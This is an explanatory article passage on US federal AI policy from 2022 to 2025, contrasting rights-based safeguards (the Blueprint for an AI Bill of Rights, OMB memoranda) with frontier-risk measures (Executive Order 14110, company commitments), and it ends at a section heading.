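# Rights protection and frontier risk in US federal AI policy, 2022–2025

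## The two framings and the tools a president has

Between 2022 and 2025 the White House made most of the United States' national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress passed no general AI law in those years. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump instead used policy papers, agreements with companies, executive orders and instructions to the civil service, which a president can issue directly or through the agencies. Most of these documents respond to one of two worries. The first is that an organization might use an automated system to decide something about a person, such as a benefit claim or a job application, and harm that person through error or discrimination. The second is that a very capable AI model might help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer network, or might escape human control.

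Rights-based policy deals with harm to people's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to services from AI used in decisions about them. Frontier-risk policy deals with large-scale danger from the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. The labels are shorthand, and one document can contain both kinds of policy, but the two kinds lead to quite different rules.

### A lost benefit and an attacked power grid

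The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes two harms that did not require advanced technology. In one, an older American with disabilities lost home health care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The person's lawyer could not work out why, especially as the decision went against past practice, until a witness mentioned at a court hearing that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. In the other, a benefits system changed its criteria without anyone outside noticing and turned people away because of data entry errors, which surfaced only after somebody demanded an explanation.

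In the frontier-risk case, which is hypothetical, an attacker with modest skills uses a powerful model to find an unknown flaw in a utility's software and write code to exploit it, and a region loses power. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" among the abilities that could make a model a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could pose serious risks to security, the economy, public health or safety. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published there as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), included local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks among the operators that should get help with their cyber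 defenses.

In the Medicaid case the thing to regulate is a use: an algorithm that decides who gets home care. Its size hardly matters. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) applied its principles to any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, and noted that less sophisticated tools can do such harm too. The later rules for federal agencies are just as broad. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, give the example of a health-risk score at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs on logistic regression, a statistical method far older than chatbots. (Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 rules, so the article is partly an insider's account. Andrew Selbst is a law professor.)

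In the grid attack case, regulation targets the model itself, regardless of how people use it. Biden's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, even if the developer had added safeguards against dangerous requests. A Medicaid eligibility formula is far too small to meet that definition. A model that could attack a grid can fall entirely outside the rights rules if nobody uses it to make decisions about people.

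The duty falls on different organizations for a practical reason. A state that adopts an eligibility algorithm can test it on its own applicants, tell them about it and reverse mistakes, while the company that sold the software may never see a case file. OSTP addressed designers and developers as well as deployers, the organizations that put a system to use. But when Biden's officials turned the principles into binding rules for federal agencies, they gave the duty to the agency using the system, even if it had bought the system from a vendor. In a grid attack, the user is a criminal who will not be stopped by a duty to file assessments. The developer is better placed to act because it knows what it is training, can test the model before outsiders have access, and can guard the weights, the stored parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. Biden therefore imposed his reporting duty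 on developers and on anyone holding a very large computing cluster.

The timing of checks depends on whether the harm can be remedied. Rights-based checks continue throughout a system's working life. They include a test under realistic conditions before launch, monitoring afterwards, and a right to appeal to a human against an adverse decision. An agency that loses an appeal can restore someone's home care, though it cannot give back the months without it. Nobody can recall model weights after a theft or a public release, so frontier-risk checks take place during training and before release. Biden wanted information even about planned training, and Trump's 2026 order provides for government access to a model, if the developer agrees, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

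The two framings differ most in the evidence they use. Rights-based policy draws largely on decisions and their effects, such as wrongful denials, error rates, gaps between groups, and explanations that do not match what the system did. A single client's file can establish a failure, and OSTP wanted assessments made public whenever possible. Frontier-risk policy has to rely on evidence about what a model *could* do. Much of this evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it to find its flaws. The results are forecasts. A model that finds holes in test software may still fail against a well-defended utility, and one that fails the test may succeed later with better tools. The results are also harder to publish, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks is useful to attackers. Trump's 2026 order calls for a classified benchmarking process.

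Both framings include safety, although people often use the word to tell them apart. "Safe and effective systems" is the first principle of the Blueprint. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, also paired rights with safety. It was the first set of rules for agency AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how federal agencies run, and its safety category included AI with significant effects on critical infrastructure. Rules about use therefore cover a federal agency that uses AI to help run a hydroelectric dam, while frontier-risk policy covers the developer of a model that could attack the dam. If an agency used a frontier model to screen benefit claims, both kinds of policy would apply to that model.

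### From white papers to statutes

How much each policy could achieve depended on the form in which the White House issued it. Six forms recur, and they differ in whom they bind and what it takes to undo them.

A white paper binds nobody. OSTP stated at the front of the Blueprint that it is not government policy and gives no one a right to enforce in court. A new administration can abandon a white paper without any formal act, by no longer mentioning it. Its influence comes from its wording, which later officials may copy into a stronger document, as OMB did with parts of the Blueprint.

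A voluntary commitment applies only to the companies that make it. If a company drops its commitment, the government has little to enforce, short of a case that the company deceived consumers. Seven leading AI companies made such commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that Trump's voluntary reviews will also have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

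An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It has legal force only if the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). It mainly governs officials and usually affects private parties indirectly. For example, Biden created the reporting duty by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports from companies, citing the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense.

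An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or somebody revokes or changes it. A new president can normally revoke or change it at once, for any reason, without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not belong to a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's revocation in 2009. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, but the president can veto the bill, and one study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of orders. If Congress writes an order's terms into a statute, as it did with some sanctions on Russia, a president can no longer remove them with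 a new order.

Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes this point about Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told his advisers to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

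OMB memoranda bind federal agencies. They bind companies only through the terms on which agencies buy from them, and they give citizens no grounds to sue. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, states that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. The Medicaid client would have gained little from such a memorandum because a state made the decision. OMB can undo a memorandum by writing another. A single sentence in M-25-21 "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10.

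Friedler and Selbst call these memoranda "intermediate instruments". The memoranda must be specific enough for an agency to follow and OMB to check, yet general enough to cover both detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing suicide risk among veterans.

A memorandum ranks formally below an executive order, but the AI memoranda had more practical force over agencies. An agency had to apply the safeguards OMB prescribed for consequential uses, called minimum practices, or stop using the AI. A statute also required OMB to issue such guidance, so revoking Biden's order could not remove that requirement. OMB also applied the 2025 memorandum to independent regulatory agencies, which Biden had excluded from his order's definition of an agency.

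An agency rule can bind companies and private citizens directly if a statute gives the agency that power. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the important ones before it issues the final rule. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies act. Courts cannot use that act to review a president's own actions directly, as Richards notes, but they can use it against an agency carrying out an executive order. Repealing a rule usually requires going through the same procedure again. A proposed rule, by contrast, binds nobody, and the agency can let it lapse. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule on reports from AI developers in September 2024.

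A statute can bind agencies, companies and future presidents. Congress can change it only by passing another, and courts can strike it down if it conflicts with the Constitution. A president who dislikes a statute may enforce it less vigorously but cannot revoke it.

### The main instruments, October 2022 to December 2025

| Date | Instrument | Form | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 4, 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | White paper | Five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access |
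| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Voluntary guidance | Method for organizations to manage risks at a tolerance they choose |
| February 16, 2023 | Executive Order 14091 | Executive order | Racial equity, including work against algorithmic discrimination |
| July 21, 2023 | Promises from leading AI companies | Voluntary commitment | Steps to manage the risks of their models |
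| September 12, 2023 | Promises from eight more companies | Voluntary commitment | Extension of the July commitments |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Rights protections and frontier-model reporting in one order |
| March 28, 2024 | M-24-10 | OMB memorandum | Minimum practices for agencies' own use of AI |
| September 2024 | BIS reporting rule | Proposed agency rule | Regular reports from developers of the most powerful models |
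| September 24, 2024 | M-24-18 | OMB memorandum | Requirements for agencies buying AI |
| January 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Executive order | Revocation of Executive Orders 14110 and 14091, among others |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Executive order | Review of actions under Executive Order 14110; call for an action plan |
| April 3, 2025 | M-25-21 | OMB memorandum | Replacement for M-24-10 |
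| April 3, 2025 | M-25-22 | OMB memorandum | Replacement for M-24-18 |
| April 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Executive order | Less enforcement against practices that discriminate by effect without intent |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department decision | New name for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) |
| July 23, 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | Policy plan | Trump administration's agenda for AI development and adoption |
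| December 11, 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | Executive order | Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws |

The events of 2026, Executive Order 14409 among them, serve to test what lasted.

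## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint as a white paper on October 4, 2022, a year after announcing that it would develop a bill of rights for a world with AI. The Blueprint introduced many of the safeguards that Biden's officials later made binding on federal agencies. Its principles take up three pages and address the reader directly ("You should not face discrimination by algorithms"). A much longer technical companion follows, intended as a handbook for anyone who builds, uses or oversees automated systems. For each principle, it describes cases of harm, lists what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of laws and practices already in use.

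### Which systems it covers

OSTP's Blueprint applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

OSTP made the first condition very easy to meet by defining an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how officials carry out a policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. The definition includes systems based on machine learning or ordinary statistics. It excludes only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which has no influence on a decision. It therefore covers both video games and a spreadsheet that adds up points for public housing applicants.

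The second condition is the narrower one. OSTP sorted the relevant effects into three groups: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment; and access to resources such as health care, financial services and government benefits. The housing spreadsheet clearly qualifies. A game that only keeps score probably does not, but one that profiles its players for advertisers might, since OSTP listed ad-targeting systems among its examples. The list also includes plagiarism detectors, tenant screening, ankle monitors, wellness apps and software that matches signatures on mail-in ballots.

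The Blueprint's test covers potential effects, so nobody has to show that a system has hurt someone. OSTP also wanted organizations to look for harm to whole communities, which can be hard to see in one person's records. It did not define "meaningfully", although whether a borderline system is covered depends on that word. It did say that protections should be proportionate to the harm or the risk of it.

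### Testing before deployment

The five principles are safe and effective systems; protection from algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback.

One of OSTP's examples under "safe and effective systems" is a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it when an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed. Its false alarms also made staff less attentive. The main remedy for such failures in the Blueprint's technical companion is testing before deployment.

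The hospital would start from any existing best practices for testing in its field, then test the model in conditions as close as possible to those on its wards. OSTP warned that each deployment may need new tests if conditions differ, so good results from another hospital might not be enough. The tests should cover the staff as well as the software, because a nurse who has dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss the next alarm too, and running the model on old patient records would not reveal this.

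Next, the hospital compares the model with its existing practice. If doctors and nurses currently spot sepsis without the model, their performance is the baseline, and the model should match it before launch and for as long as it is in use. Finally, the hospital decides what to do with the results. OSTP specified that the options should include not deploying the system.

Without the option of not deploying a system, testing might produce only a report. An organization that has already paid for software has a strong reason to use it even if it tests badly. OSTP therefore wanted responsibility to rest with people senior enough to act promptly and give risk enough weight against competing concerns. Under the Blueprint, staff should also check the system's predictions against actual outcomes after launch, and return to an earlier system if performance falls too far.

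The Blueprint set no pass mark for testing and gave no outside body the power to overrule a bad decision to deploy. Its baseline was human performance, so a poor system could meet it if it replaced a worse procedure. OSTP expected later sector-specific standards to supply the detail. OMB reused several of the sentences on testing in M-24-10, which, unlike the Blueprint, bound agencies.

### The other four principles

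OSTP defines algorithmic discrimination as occurring when automated systems contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people because of their race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impacts, the discrimination need not be intentional. One example in the technical companion is a hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The companion recommends disparity assessments, in which an organization measures how a system performs for different groups, both before launch and in use. The organization should document any disparity and justify continuing to use the system. It should also compare several possible models and choose the one with the least adverse impact.

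A central data privacy practice is to collect only the data that a specific, narrow goal requires, and to delete it on a set timetable. Before using the data for something else, an organization should assess the new privacy risks. OSTP's examples include breathing machines for sleep apnea that sent usage data to patients' insurers, which could then refuse to pay for the machines. The patients did not know that anyone but their doctor was monitoring them.

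The principle of notice and explanation would have helped the Medicaid client whose lawyer learned only in court that the state used an algorithm to determine eligibility. The Blueprint's technical companion calls for an accurate explanation of the factors behind a decision, given with the decision or soon after it. OSTP wanted only fully transparent models used in high-stakes settings, meaning models whose behavior people can explain in advance. Under a strict reading, this would keep most large neural networks out of criminal sentencing, because even their developers cannot fully explain them.

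The last principle is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a human who can fix mistakes. The companion describes a woman whose hospital's software confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found out what had gone wrong, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. OSTP therefore asked that when a human reviewer overturns a decision, the organization enter the new decision throughout the system, reverse the consequences of the old one, and take steps to prevent a repeat.

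### Where the principles came from

Friedler and Selbst trace the Blueprint back to 2014. That year, a coalition of civil rights groups published the "Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data", which called for fairness, personal control of information and protection from inaccurate data. President Obama's OSTP warned in a report that big data analysis could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment and other areas. Academics also held their first meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The civil rights and academic circles overlapped from the start, as two people from Upturn, a technology policy nonprofit in Washington, advised on the principles and spoke at the meeting.

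In 2016, OSTP published a second report, on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, and members of the academic group drafted their own principles for accountable algorithms. Two of the drafters, Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, were working at OSTP when it prepared the Blueprint. By then, people spoke of "AI" and "biometrics" instead of "big data". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, noted this change in *The Leadership Conference Comments to FTC on Protecting Privacy and Civil Rights* but said the issues were the same.

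OSTP acknowledged that some of the Blueprint's ideas came from the fair information practice principles, which go back to a 1973 government report on computer records. By 2019 companies, governments and researchers had also published enough lists of AI principles for one review to analyze 84 of them. Friedler and Selbst note that OSTP's five principles roughly match the most common ones. The companion, which sets out concrete practices, was more original than the principles.

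OSTP also spent a year gathering outside views. It co-hosted six panel discussions, set up an email address for comments, and held two listening sessions that drew more than 300 people in total. It received 130 responses to a request for information about biometric technologies, such as facial recognition. It met privately with civil rights groups, researchers, trade associations and companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

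### Exceptions for police and national security

In its disclaimer, OSTP made the white paper non-binding, ruled out using it to interpret any existing law, and acknowledged that some of the protections would require new laws or policies. The online edition of the companion, the White House's *From Principles to Practice*, is now an archived page labeled "frozen in time".

The Blueprint's largest exceptions are for police, national security and intelligence work. OSTP wrote that the principles leave government agencies free to do whatever the law already allows, including in these areas. Police may withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. For defense and national security, OSTP pointed to separate ethics principles at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible". Yet the Blueprint's list of covered systems includes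 predictive policing and real-time facial recognition, so police may use a covered facial recognition system without ever telling the people it identifies.

### Reception

Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the Blueprint and asked what would come next. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference, said it could help establish "rules of the road" (*AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination*, 2022). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the administration to make sure that the government's own systems met the goals (*White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document*, 2022). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had promised something similar in its launch announcement, describing the agency actions announced that day as "only a down payment".

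ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union called the principles an important step but wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The text already contained exceptions for police and national security. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy and civil rights group in New York, argued in a statement of October 4, 2022, that the country needed broad bans on technologies like facial recognition. OSTP proposed no general ban on facial recognition, but it did oppose continuous surveillance in schools, workplaces and housing where it is likely to limit people's rights, and wanted any other surveillance to be strictly necessary and proportionate.

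Other critics thought the Blueprint too weak. Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reported that Wired had called it "toothless against Big Tech", and Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told dot.LA that the name "bill of rights" was "grandiose" for something that was not a law. They were right that it had no legal force, as OSTP had acknowledged in its disclaimer. The Blueprint imposed no new duties on companies, but a company that ignored it could still violate existing ones cited in the companion, such as a lender's obligation to give reasons for refusing credit.

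Business groups had the opposite worry. In *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the HR Policy Association stressed with some relief that the document was only a blueprint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022) raised four objections, some better supported by the Blueprint's text than others.

The Chamber complained that OSTP had not consulted openly, and that its only formal request for information dealt with biometrics. The second point is accurate, and OSTP's list of consultations includes no call for comments on a draft. But OSTP also listed the Chamber and its AI working group among the organizations it met. The Chamber also found the definition of an automated system too broad. The definition is extremely broad, but the Chamber ignored the second half of the scope test, which excludes much of what the definition covers.

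The Chamber objected to independent evaluation that gave journalists and auditors "unfiltered access to the full system" when no agreed auditing standards existed. Its point about standards was fair, but it assembled the quotation from two sentences and dropped OSTP's condition that access must respect privacy, security and the law, including intellectual property law. Its last objection was that privacy and AI are different issues. OSTP addressed them together because companies feed the profiles they build from personal data into systems that make decisions about people.

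In the summer of 2023, as Biden prepared an executive order on AI, civil rights and technology groups asked him to make the Blueprint's five principles its centerpiece, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* (2023). Two weeks later the Chamber replied with *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023). It objected to agencies treating a white paper as policy and filed requests for records on whether they were using it in federal purchasing. The disclaimer supports the Chamber to the extent that no agency could cite the Blueprint as a source of authority. But OSTP had also written that the Blueprint should inform policy decisions where existing law gave no guidance, so it had planned for the Blueprint to be adopted in later rules.

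### What it left out

The Blueprint hardly addresses frontier risk. Its body does not mention foundation models, AI help with building weapons, or loss of human control. It also does not call for reporting training to the government or protecting model weights.

A few passages in the Blueprint come close to addressing frontier risk. OSTP listed electrical grid controls among the covered systems, told organizations to consider deliberate misuse, and opposed building systems meant to violate other people's safety. These passages would apply to a utility's own control software but offer little protection against an attacker using a general-purpose model. The testing guidance also fits such a model badly because it relies on an intended use and a known setting, and a general-purpose model may have thousands of both.

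OSTP based its case on harms that people had already reported, mostly from narrow systems for scoring, sorting or watching people. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out, and Friedler and Selbst say the public attention that followed prompted a flurry of new White House action on AI.

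## How Executive Order 14110 came to hold both framings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, giving anyone with a web browser a tool that could write code, draft letters and answer questions. White House policy had barely addressed frontier risk at that point. By the time Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, frontier risk had become the basis of a legal duty on companies. Rights-based policy also advanced in those months, and it did so before frontier-risk policy.

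### The equity order

In February 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14091* (White House, 2023), a broad order on racial equity. Most of it deals with budgets, contracts and outreach to communities that government has served badly, and only a few lines concern AI. Biden directed agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", as far as the law allowed. He also told them to consider consulting their civil rights offices about automated systems and protecting the public from algorithmic discrimination. The order took its definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word from OSTP's Blueprint, a nonbinding white paper published four months earlier.

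Data & Society, a New York research institute, welcomed the direct link between racial inequality, civil rights and automated decisions in *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023). The instructions were weaker, since Biden specified no test for agencies to run on their AI and only encouraged independent agencies to comply.

### Four company heads at the White House

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and President Biden dropped by. According to a White House readout (2023), he and Harris wanted the companies to reduce "both the current and potential risks" of AI to individuals, society and national security. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Susan Rice, the domestic policy adviser, took part.

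Officials asked the companies to act in line with the Blueprint, which was written mainly with narrow decision systems in mind. The discussion was closer to frontier-risk policy, covering how open companies should be about their systems, how to test whether those systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The companies then asked for another meeting, on cybersecurity.

Rights-based policy also made some progress that month. Friedler and Selbst's list of White House actions includes a May announcement that OMB would publish draft rules on agencies' use of AI for public comment later in the year.

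### The argument over present harms and extinction

Outside the White House, people worried about AI were arguing over which risks should come first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose major donors include the Musk Foundation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, and several of the researchers who wrote that paper objected.

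One of them was Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. For example, a hiring tool that marks down women is already harming them, and officials who focus on extinction may never get to it. Mitchell also thought it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and defining such a threshold became a practical problem for the White House that summer.

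A University of California researcher who analyzes language models had another reason for not signing. He found too little in the letter about concrete dangers and workable plans, Shani Murray reported for the university. He feared that models would seem intelligent enough to use at scale in critical applications, then prove too unreliable. Hospitals had had much the same problem with the sepsis model described in the Blueprint.

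The best-known appeal for early action on catastrophic risk came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The sentence gave no argument or probability, so its weight came from its signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of those company heads, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had been at the White House 26 days earlier.

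Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" for AI. The public, he said, had given little thought to pandemics before COVID-19. Setting up institutions takes time, so a government that waits for proof of a catastrophic risk may have nothing ready. Hendrycks wanted governments to confront the threat to human existence while they also dealt with malicious use and misinformation. He and Mitchell therefore disagreed about whether work on catastrophe would displace work on harms already happening, a question that events could test.

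Different people argued for waiting on frontier-risk policy and on rights policy. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it was premature to debate existential risk when nobody could yet design a machine that learned as well as a cat. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. On rights, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had objected to outside evaluation of automated systems while there were no agreed auditing standards.

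The Chamber's point applied at least as well to frontier models. When seven companies promised in July to test theirs, the text they agreed to described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Rather than treat the lack of standards as a reason to wait, Biden used his October order to assign the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write them.

### What the companies promised

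On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have staff and outsiders red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also agreed to help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

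The companies' promise on red-teaming listed frontier risks and rights concerns together. Companies were to give significant attention to whether a model could help somebody make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or find and exploit software flaws, whether it could control physical systems or copy itself, and, last on the list, to bias and discrimination. A company can test for all of these before release, but its test for bias reveals little about how a benefits office will use the model.

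Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text named GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien found the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. The wording excluded every model the public was then using. It gave no measure of power, so Mitchell's question about the pause letter remained unanswered.

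Eight more companies signed on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which they signed, applied instead to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, any of these companies that never overtook GPT-4 could have signed without ever releasing a model that the commitments covered.

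Officials presented the promises as temporary. In July, officials described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming.

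Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 15 companies and Apple, which had joined in July 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent.

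The companies did worst on guarding model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reason not to describe its defenses to thieves, so those that scored zero may have had defenses they kept private. Some signatories also built few models of their own. The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, but public records cannot show what those companies would have done without the promises. Low scores are still a problem for a policy meant to earn public trust, because outsiders had no other way to judge it. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the promises when Trump revoked the order that was supposed to build on them.

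The July announcement, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions that Harris had met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders earlier that month. It also repeats the plan for OMB's draft rules. No company promised those leaders anything comparable about hiring, lending or benefits, although the research promise covered discrimination and privacy in general terms.

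### The order, section by section

The structure of Biden's October order kept the two framings largely apart. The order opens with a statement of purpose, followed by eight principles, with safety and security first and equity and civil rights fourth. The operative sections of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) divide as follows.

| Section | Subject | Main framing | Example of what Biden ordered |
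|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | Frontier risk | Reports from developers of the most powerful models |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | Neither | Faster visa processing for AI specialists |
| 6 | Workers | Rights | Labor Department principles for employers that use AI |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | Rights | Guidance on hiring, tenant screening and public benefits |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Mostly rights | A program to record clinical errors caused by AI |
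| 9 | Privacy | Rights | A review of personal data that agencies buy |
| 10 | Agencies' own use of AI | Mostly rights | OMB rules with required safeguards |
| 11 | Work with other countries | Both | A plan for international technical standards |
| 12 | Coordination | Neither | A White House AI Council |

Neither framing dominates the order by length. Section 4 fills about eight pages of the Federal Register, as do sections 6 to 9 combined. Section 10 adds about five more.

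Much of section 4 concerns weapons. Biden ordered the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether a model's output could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He had the Defense Department commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. OSTP was to write a framework encouraging companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders. The Commerce Department was to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards.

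Section 4 also covers a few rights concerns. In the part on fake content, Biden asked for ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of real people without their consent. He also ordered a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which was to include safeguards for uses that might affect Americans' rights or safety.

Section 7 comes closest to addressing the case of the Medicaid client who lost home care. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to publish a plan addressing how states and localities use automated systems in the benefit programs it oversees. The plan was meant to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer, all of which that client lacked. The error-recording program in section 8 would similarly apply to a hospital whose sepsis model performs badly.

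Biden was more cautious on policing. He gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, surveillance and crime prediction. He told agencies to use their civil rights offices to fight discrimination in federal programs but exempted the agencies' civil and criminal enforcement work, much as OSTP's Blueprint had made allowances for the police.

The civil rights groups that had asked for the Blueprint to be the order's centerpiece got part of what they wanted. Biden cited it in the principle on civil rights, and he told OMB to draw on it when writing the required safeguards for agencies. He did not extend its five principles to private companies.

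### A duty for developers, guidance for employers

The order's force is clearer from its verbs than from its headings. In section 4, Biden wrote that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" companies to report on the most powerful models, and set a 90-day deadline. In section 7, he gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. He only encouraged the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider requiring the companies they regulate to check their lending models for bias.

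A developer training a large enough model would therefore have to send information to the government. An employer whose software marks down women's résumés would have no new duty under the order, though if it had federal contracts, it would eventually receive guidance about the law it already had to follow. A bank would not be affected unless a regulator took up Biden's suggestion. None of the people affected could sue under the order, because Biden included the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

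This reflected existing law as well as priorities. Civil rights law already covered employers and banks, and agencies could already enforce it. No existing rule required a laboratory to tell the government what it was training, so the 2023 order had a larger gap to fill there. Biden could also cite a defense statute to require the reports, whereas a general duty on private employers to test their software would probably have needed a new law. Congress had given the lending regulators a degree of independence, so he encouraged them to act instead of ordering them to.

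Most of section 4 was guidance too. NIST's testing guidelines and the DNA screening framework were voluntary for companies, although Biden told agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Besides the reports on powerful models, his main plan for binding private companies was a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

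On rights, Biden used his firmest language for federal agencies, which he had the authority to direct. He gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance containing "required minimum risk-management practices" for agency uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

### Harris in London

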